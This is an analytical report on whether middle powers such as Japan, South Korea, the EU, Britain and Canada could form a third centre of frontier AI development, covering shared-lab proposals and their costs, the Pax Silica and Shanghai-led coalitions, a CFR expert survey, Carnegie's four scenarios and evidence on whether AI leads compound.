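Japan is focusing more on AI for machines than on chatbots. Its Noetra initiative, selected by a government agency and funded by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots, factories and vehicles. Brookings considers it a promising start because Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory data that others can't easily reproduce. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 chips from the US company Nvidia, and it doesn't expect its robotics model until around 2030. China is also far ahead in robotics.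 It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan.

South Korea comes closest to having a model industry of its own. The government supports several groups of companies that compete to build a national model. According to the Korean science ministry, South Korea had eight models on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, and added four more in the first half of 2026. However, models on the list are not necessarily near the frontier. South Korea's memory chips give it some bargaining power, but it lacks the money to match the leading labs.

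### Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU has the money and the market that the other contenders lack, but it has trouble using them together. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. When the European Commission invited bids on 30 July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and hoped that private investors would add at least €20 billion. Brookings notes that the public commitment had shrunk over those 18 months. The first gigafactory won't open until about mid-2028.

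Part of the delay comes from arguments among member states over who will host the computers, whose company will lead and who will pay. Mistral, the strongest European lab, still develops models but now also hosts other companies' models and sells computing capacity. This is a sensible business, but it does little to show that Europe can support a frontier lab. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe weakens its bargaining position by lacking a common semiconductor policy, despite ASML's importance to chipmakers.

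Britain's government has a unit called Sovereign AI that invests in start-ups much like a venture capital firm. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) cites the unit's investment in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, as an example of building on a national strength. Isomorphic is a sister company of Google DeepMind, so this strength is partly American-owned. Canada has Cohere, respected research institutes, and plenty of energy and minerals. Brookings' plan for a middle-power coalition includes Britain and Canada only as possible later members.

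### A frontier lab with many owners

The main argument for pooling resources is that each candidate has something the others need. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in the most detail and proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. The proposal comes from 29 researchers and policy specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. A shorter version for the public, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, is on the OECD's AI website.

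Attempts to build a third centre of AI power start from a dilemma. A country that adopts foreign AI gives another state the power to cut it off, copy its data or withhold the best models, but avoiding foreign AI risks leaving it behind economically and militarily. National labs don't solve the problem, because each country would pay separately for the most expensive part of developing AI.

Countries can share the cost of training a model, which doesn't depend on how many people later use it. The OECD version compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, ten countries that split it equally pay $660 million each, and each can still run the finished model on its own computers. Training ten equivalent models separately would cost $66 billion.

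Abecassis and colleagues estimate costs by extending past trends. A leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025, and the price has been rising 2.4-fold a year, so by 2028 it would be

0.48 × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion.

The hardware for a leading cluster cost $3 billion in 2025. If that cost rises 1.9-fold a year, it will reach about $20.6 billion in 2028. These figures are uncertain, and the projection already looks too low. It implies $5.7 billion for the leading cluster of 2026, whereas Colossus 2 would cost about $36 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch's estimate includes buildings and power equipment, but even if hardware were only half of the total, it would cost about three times the projected amount.

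The proposed lab would start with little compute. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in Epoch AI's list of known clusters, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The list misses most of the world's chips, but the proportions show how the G7 countries' pooled machines would compare with those of China and the United States. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories, with over 100,000 chips each, to close part of the gap by 2027, but that date has already slipped by about a year.

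The memo is more optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either work outside the United States and China or originally came from elsewhere. The memo suggests that countries could "call home" many of them with high salaries and a project they believed in. But the count includes researchers born abroad who have since built careers in California, so it measures ties to other countries rather than willingness to live there.

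Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and get access to the models in proportion. A few main sites would house most of the work, and appointed managers would run the project without asking every government for approval. The plan is based on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with Boeing. Unlike either of them, this project would have to depend on its main rival for its most important component. According to the memo's notes, its computing power would in practice come from American chips.

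### What it would really cost

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that people debating a third centre had faced its cost. In the week after the June cut-off, he estimated in *The Moonshot* what a serious attempt would need (Leicht, 2026). He says his numbers could be well off but should be the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
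| Measures to keep voters on side, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including stock they would give up by leaving American labs | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
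| Total | $486–511 billion |

The memo's training run would use only a small part of the three million chips, because a lab also needs chips for thousands of experiments and for the AI agents that do much of its programming. The total is six times what the five gigafactories were supposed to provide. In an interview recorded in June 2026 (Reed, 2026), Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it near $600 billion now.

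Rich democracies could afford $500 billion spread over four years and many treasuries, an amount comparable to what governments have borrowed in past emergencies. But the EU's €10 billion of public money for gigafactories is only about one-fortieth of that. Finance ministers would also be paying for a product with no proven customers.

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea have too much to lose from a quarrel with Washington, which could offer any one of them data centres and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving. To discourage this, members would have to irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and computers. Each government would also appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the lab, and a separate company would do the technical work.

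The hardest problem is buying the chips. A government that withheld Fable from foreigners would have little reason to sell them the means to build their own. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales, the coalition would stop supplying the machines and materials that Nvidia needs, and Nvidia would then lobby the White House on the coalition's behalf.

Withholding ASML's machines from the United States might work once. Liu recalls that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. ASML's machines are far harder to replace than chemicals, so the threat would remain effective for longer, but carrying it out would give the United States a strong reason to find a substitute.

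Leicht disagrees most with Abecassis and colleagues about what happens if the project falls short. They think it would still leave its members with better infrastructure, trained people and more influence in negotiations. Leicht considers a lab that stays a few months behind to be mostly a waste. He argues that it couldn't copy America's best models if America restricted access to them, and that buying them would be cheaper if America sold them freely. He does allow for some benefits, such as a secure model for sensitive data. Those seem more valuable than he suggests, because a hospital system that lost access to an American model would be much better off with one six months older than with none.

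### Smaller plans

The two Brookings proposals would require less. European supporters of the third AI stack that Brookings described in 2025 want to invest €300 billion over ten years. Samsung's chips for running models and new chipmaking methods from the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon might eventually reduce reliance on Nvidia and ASML. The partners could avoid creating another institution by working through the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-hosted group of governments. The group could agree on standards, but it would need a very different budget and very different powers to build data centres.

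By September 2026, Brookings had narrowed the aim further. *Middle power AI agency* proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries share what needs scale, such as large training runs, while each controls how it uses them. The coalition would use American chips and even Chinese open-weight models where these were safe and cheap. It would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other systems where a government might refuse a Chinese controller however cheap it was.

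Its best idea is for governments to promise part of their purchasing to the coalition's suppliers, which could then borrow against the orders, as Airbus could with its first customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, two hundred times the public money on offer for gigafactories. The promise must be binding. Europe's earlier cloud project, Gaia-X, spent years on standards with no product and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

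| Proposal | Money | First results | Who decides | American chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | Next few years | Appointed managers under member states | Needed |
| Leicht | About $500 billion over four years | Frontier model within about two years | A company, with an envoy from each government | 3 million needed |
| Brookings, 2025 | €300 billion over ten years | No date | An existing group of governments | Needed for years |
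| Brookings, 2026 | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Noetra's models, around 2028 and 2030 | Supermajority of members | Needed, with a stockpile as insurance |

Brookings concedes that European and national funds can plausibly provide only tens of billions. It suggests a common European bond to raise more, but every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget. The 2026 plan also starts with a Japanese programme whose first major model is two years away, about as long as it took France to lose its place near the frontier.

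None of these plans removes the reliance on American chips. The 2026 plan handles it best, because a stock of spare chips and software that can move between suppliers would keep hospitals and power grids running through a short dispute. A frontier lab would fall behind much sooner, because it constantly needs new chips.

### Whether to compete somewhere else

Before estimating the cost of his moonshot, Leicht had argued for a different strategy. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers have already lost the race to build frontier AI and should compete at using it. Leicht and Ball think a country with good institutions could reorganise its hospitals, tax offices and factories around AI faster than the countries that invented it. In the version published by the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), they warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that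 never arrives".

This is persuasive where a few months' delay matters little. In the interview with Reed, Leicht gives the example of a European company that learns of a new material a few months after an American company does. If production takes two years to start anyway, the delay may not matter. But adoption depends on access. Leicht and Ball ask what arrangements could guarantee access, and four months later the June cut-off showed that America's allies had no such guarantee. Supporters of a shared lab reply that a country becomes more vulnerable as it gets better at adoption, because losing its supplier would halt more of its economy.

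Leicht's view has changed less than the title of his later essay suggests. He still prefers that middle powers make themselves useful to the American industry by hosting data centres and supplying parts it can't do without. He thinks they would need the moonshot if that failed, and he expects that no government will pay for it. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's honesty about the cost but replies that the essay risks becoming a case for doing nothing.

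Adam Segal doubts that a coalition would have enough time, because in his scenario it would fall further behind while it was still building. Abecassis and colleagues agree that this could happen but treat it as a reason to hurry. Their argument was stronger in November 2025 than it is now, because a year has passed without a founding agreement, and the leading labs have used that year to hand more of their research to AI.

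Gideon Rachman objected in The Straits Times on 24 November 2026 that smaller nations are already too dependent. If he is right, a middle-power lab could have enough money and engineers and still fail, because the United States could threaten tariffs or stop sharing intelligence about Ukraine. Leicht shares this worry and sees no solution within AI policy.

Brookings answers that the dependence is mutual, since American companies need European optics, Japanese materials and Korean memory. In its view, distrust between potential partners explains the lack of cooperation so far but is not a reason to give up. That is fair, but mutual dependence protects middle powers only if they respond as a group, and GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) noted in September that they still had to figure out how to work together.

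A proposal from Forethought instead advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China and to insist on lasting access to frontier AI in return. Its author thinks lasting access would be hard to secure, because it is unclear what Britain could do if the United States later broke the agreement.

### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

Governments have mostly aligned with one of the large powers while keeping some projects of their own. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment as one of four reasonable strategies, along with specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other countries and hedging between suppliers. Many countries now do several of these at once.

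The United States founded the Pax Silica coalition on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the UAE signed next (Hudson Institute, 2026), and India joined in February 2026 during the Delhi summit (Lokmat Times, 2026). The summit had raised hopes of a third centre of AI power, but its results were India's entry into an American coalition and an Emirati supercomputer with American chips.

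Another nine or ten signatories joined Pax Silica in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. That brought the total to 24, and it reached 25 by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The AI Opportunity Statement, also from 2026, has 35 signatories, who promise to favour growth over strict regulation of AI.

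The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, after France initially opposed signing. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Signing is at least partly consistent with that goal, because Europe also wants to protect its supplies from Chinese pressure.

Since the summer a smaller group has moved closer to Washington. In November, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according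 to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

The list of signatories complicates any plan for a shared frontier lab. It includes Australia, one of Leicht's three starting members, and all three countries he wanted to invite later. The EU and Canada did not sign. His lab would also rely on former employees of American labs bringing their know-how, which is close to what the signatories have promised to prevent.

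The founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization aims to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Venezuela among the members. The organisation is outside the United Nations, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he said AI could not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

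So far China has offered the organisation's members a say in rules and some training. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Of the named members, only China has a frontier lab, and the headquarters are in Shanghai. China, one of the two existing poles, created the organisation, although Guterres's words at its launch could describe the aims of a third.

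Most of the natural partners for a third stack have joined one of the two groupings. Brookings suggested nine in 2025: Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea, the UAE and Britain. Five have since signed Pax Silica, and Brazil helped found China's organisation. Even within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which Liu cites as a model of non-alignment, Singapore has joined Pax Silica, while Indonesia and Laos have joined China's organisation.

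### Coalitions without either power

A few groups exclude both the United States and China, but none has the funds and chips to train a frontier model. The EU is the most important, with its own laws, budget and single market, but it has no frontier lab. French and British computing centres have a joint research project on federated learning, a method of training a model across several sites without moving the data from any of them. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* offers as proof that cooperation works, includes American laboratories.

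Joining Pax Silica is some evidence against a third pole, because it shows that governments turn to the United States when they want security quickly. But the declaration concerns supply chains and doesn't stop Japan from training a model or Europe from building a gigafactory. Brookings, which favours an independent effort, admits that the American framework remains the default because middle powers have built no alternative.

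The more serious question is whether Washington would let its partners build a third centre. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning against joining rival groups, but could not establish whether it would be sent. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both camps, is the obvious target. But the draft never mentions China, and its objection to any "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" could also apply to a European-Japanese lab.

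Most of the likely members of such a lab already belong to Pax Silica. If they went ahead over American objections and kept receiving chips, that would be good evidence of a third pole. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called on Britain to help lead closer cooperation among middle powers. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration the next month.

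## Expert surveys and scenarios for the coming decade

A government that pays for a data centre or a national lab today is betting on what AI will be like in the 2030s. Just under half of foreign policy experts expect that only a few actors will still be able to build frontier models then, and the rest expect that dozens will. Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead in AI will grow or shrink once AI does more of the research.

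### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations published a survey in July 2026 with 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June. It recruited respondents by email from its individual and corporate members and from the Council of Councils, a global network of foreign policy institutes. About two-thirds of respondents answered every section.

Respondents set two sliders, each running from 0 to 100. On the first, 0 meant that two or three actors would be able to build frontier systems in 2035, and 100 meant that dozens would. Forty-six percent of answers fell in the concentrated half and 54 percent in the diffused half. The second slider ranged from a common set of rules that all major countries follow to a separate framework in each. CFR reversed this scale when it published the results, so that 100 means fully coherent rules. On the reversed scale,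 the mean was 32 and the median 29, and more than 80 percent of responses fell below 50.

Answers on capability cluster towards the two ends of the scale. Only 10 percent of respondents chose a score between 40 and 60, compared with the roughly 20 percent that an even spread would produce. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest that the two groups hold incompatible views of the technology. One expects scaling laws to hold, which would keep frontier models expensive. The other expects new algorithms, chips or other breakthroughs to make them smaller and cheaper. This is a technical question, and only 39 percent of respondents rated their knowledge of AI at four or five on a five-point scale, compared with 73 percent for international relations.

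Expectations also differed by age. Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group made up 41 percent of those who gave their age. About 57 percent of the others expected concentration, so the majority for diffusion depends on the oldest respondents. The sample is also 84 percent North American, which is a drawback for a question about what the rest of the world will be able to build.

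### Two actors or three

The survey can't settle whether the world will have two poles or three in 2035, because both outcomes fall at the same end of the slider. Someone who expected only the United States and China to build frontier AI would have chosen 0, and so would someone who expected a European-Japanese coalition to join them. A third person might have expected only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to remain at the frontier, which would mean three actors but only one pole, the United States.

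A later question in CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire asks which AI landscape is most likely by 2035. The choices include a US-China duopoly far ahead of everyone else, a duopoly with several near-peer competitors, and "genuine multipolarity" with five or more actors at or near the frontier. A respondent who expected exactly three equal poles would have had to write that in under "other". CFR's written summaries don't give the answers to this question.

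CFR also asked which events within the next three years would change the respondents' estimates.

| Event | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on rules |
|---|---|---|
| A state takes over a leading lab | Over 60% expect concentration | – |
| A serious AI accident | Over 60% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| A US-China conflict | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect fragmentation |
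| A binding treaty | 43% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| An open-source model matches the frontier | Over 65% expect diffusion | – |
| A Global South coalition trains frontier-class models | Over 65% expect diffusion | – |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect | 44% expect more coherence |

The questionnaire describes the coalition as independent of American- and Chinese-aligned technology, which would effectively make it a third pole, so it is unsurprising that most respondents think its arrival would spread capability. CFR didn't ask how likely such a coalition is, though the respondents seem doubtful. Brandt and Segal report that 64 percent think the Global South can benefit meaningfully only if developers start building AI that uses fewer resources. But the closest option in the questionnaire is only that AI becomes "accessible at low cost",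 which could also describe a country that downloads cheap Chinese models.

CFR suggests that respondents had nuclear arms control in mind when they considered a treaty, since those agreements limited the number of countries with weapons. A treaty of that kind could stabilize a two-way balance and make it harder for a third pole to form. A plurality of respondents also thought that a bilateral US-China agreement was the most likely route to binding rules for everyone.

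75 percent of respondents expect nonstate actors to gain leverage relative to states, and nearly 70 percent expect the frontier labs and large technology firms to gain the most. The other options were armed groups, campaigners and criminals, so respondents don't necessarily see the labs as rivals to Washington. Most respondents had probably answered before the June cut-off, which came four days before the survey closed.

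The survey is good evidence of what people in American foreign policy circles believe, and some of them advise governments. It is much weaker evidence of what 2035 will be like, because CFR chose respondents for their membership, not for a record of accurate forecasts.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

In October 2026 Winter-Levy and his co-authors published four scenarios through the Carnegie Endowment. The scenarios differ in how fast the frontier advances and in the size of the "frontier premium", meaning the gap in ability that separates leading models from cheaper ones, such as open-source models. The four combinations are called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The scenarios are meant to help middle powers choose a strategy, but the same variables also suggest when a third pole could form and whether it would last.

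Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap between the leading developers and everyone else. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because the labs have learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its models pull rapidly ahead of China's. Washington then restricts access more aggressively than it did in June 2026. A third pole would be very hard to start and probably wouldn't last, since the coalition would need chips from the government it was trying to stop depending on. China's position would also weaken, so the world would move towards a single pole. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best hope for some countries would be to control a part of the supply chain that the United States can't do without. That might secure their access, but they would still depend on the United States.

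If progress is instead slow and the gap is large, a coalition would have a strong reason to build its own model, because no cheap substitute would be good enough. It would also have time to build it. If a model takes two years to build and the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as it has since late 2024, the frontier will be 28 points higher when the model is finished. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, it will be only 12 points higher. Slow progress and a large gap are the best conditions for a third pole to form and last, provided that its members stay together and can still buy chips.

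Fast progress with a small gap would make a third frontier lab, and a fourth and fifth, cheaper to start, because each could copy much of what it needed. Many developers would probably end up near the frontier, and power would depend on who had the chips to run the most copies of their models. A coalition might be one of the larger developers for a while, but its rank could change within months. Armstrong and colleagues' race model implies that so many close competitors would also be bad for safety.

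If progress is slow and the gap is small, almost any rich country could afford a good model, but few would have a reason to pay for one. Countries would compete over how well they used AI. A third centre could last a long time, but it would matter much less, because the others would not need to plan around a coalition that could do only what they could do themselves.

The speed of progress and the size of the gap are linked. Winter-Levy and his co-authors note that progress driven by huge amounts of compute could be fast and favour the leading country. Faster progress can also widen the gap by itself, because a lag of the same number of months then means a larger difference in ability. So for the gap to stay small while progress speeds up, the followers' lag would have to shrink. Governments can use the scenarios to prepare for each case, but not to tell which one is coming.

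### Whether a lead compounds

Segal's second condition, that advanced models help to develop their successors, would make the large-gap scenarios more likely. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the strongest version of this argument. It argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow.

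This is true of the gap in capability, but not necessarily of the lag in months. If two labs have equal resources, and each one's pace depends only on how good its own models are, the follower passes through the same stages as the leader a fixed number of months later. The lag grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same stage. A shortage of chips could cause this. China has received only about a seventh as much compute as the United States since 2022, and a new coalition would probably start with less.

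The most striking evidence that progress has sped up comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. On these lines, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year before that date and about 14 percent a year after it.

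The sevenfold increase is partly due to a very slow start. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan objected, the measure leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small.

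Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If so, progress should slow once the accumulated research is used up, whereas a feedback loop would keep speeding it up. The data cover less than a year since the change, which is too short to tell.

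Researchers report that AI makes them more productive. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites self-reported gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and twofold in a METR study, and notes that both sources urge caution. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as many lines of code with Mythos, but more code doesn't translate directly into more research. Only four of the 18 people surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Around that time, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the gains were noticeable but probably too small to speed up progress much.

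Google DeepMind has given evidence for both sides. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both claims can be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing more of the work while the overall pace stays the same.

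The labs' recent history is some evidence against the compounding argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each lab separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's increase may therefore be the same improvement a year later. If leads already compounded, OpenAI should have moved out of reach during that year, but Anthropic caught up and passed it. However, AI did much less of the research in 2024 than it does now, so this is only weak evidence about the next few years.

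### How far copying can close the gap

The main force working against a compounding lead is copying. Followers learn from published research, from staff who change jobs and from the output of the leader's models. A simple formula shows how this limits the gap. Suppose the leader gains L points a year, the follower gains F points a year from its own work, and copying adds c points a year for every point of gap between them. The gap stops changing when

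gap = (L − F) / c.

If L is 14, F is 9 and c is 1, the gap settles at 5 points, close to Kimi K3's gap on 1 September. The values of F and c are illustrative. If AI then doubled the leader's pace to 28 but didn't change the follower's, the gap would grow to 19 points and settle there. It would keep growing only if the leader kept accelerating or copying kept getting harder, as it has with the American labs' protections against distillation.

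So far, the followers have kept up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a single index with a consistent scale to measure how much later each open-weight model reached the same score as a public closed model.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
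| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 175 |

The lag shows no sign of growing here, though labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. When closed models manage 12 hours of work, open ones manage about seven. If the lag stays the same until closed models manage 48 hours, open ones will manage about 28, and the difference will have grown from five hours to 20.

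Copying also reduces the leader's income. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. If customers switch to them, the leader will have less money for the next model.

All this helps China more than it would help a new coalition, because China already has labs that can turn what they learn into new models. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips and has far more money for AI than most governments, yet its Ergo model was almost six months behind the frontier when Amazon released it in December. Amazon may have a better model that it has not released, but the result suggests that money and chips alone would not quickly put a third country at the frontier.

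### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasts of when China will catch up have erred in both directions. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to predict, half in jest, that open models would reach the frontier on that date. When that date arrived, Raschka found that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Dborin had already cast doubt on the prediction by noting that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

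Scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027 looks too cautious. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, in November 2026. Scaling01 and Raschka used different indexes, so this isn't a strict test, but governments should allow for errors of several months in any such date.

The available long-range figures are about power in general, not AI. In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy institute, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, about half of them US citizens, for its *Global Foresight 2036*. Only 7 percent expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036, and 4 percent expected China to be, according to the council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026). Nearly nine in ten expected neither to dominate, but the figures don't show whether they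 expected two major powers, three or many.

Officials' expectations about AI can affect the balance of power even if they turn out to be wrong. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents, many of them serving in the US government, expect AI roughly as capable as people within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Officials who believe this, and who also believe that a lead in AI grows over time, have a reason to restrict a potential rival's access to chips before it has built anything. A middle-power coalition could then face the pressures of Chokepoint World even while AI progress was still slow enough for it to catch up.
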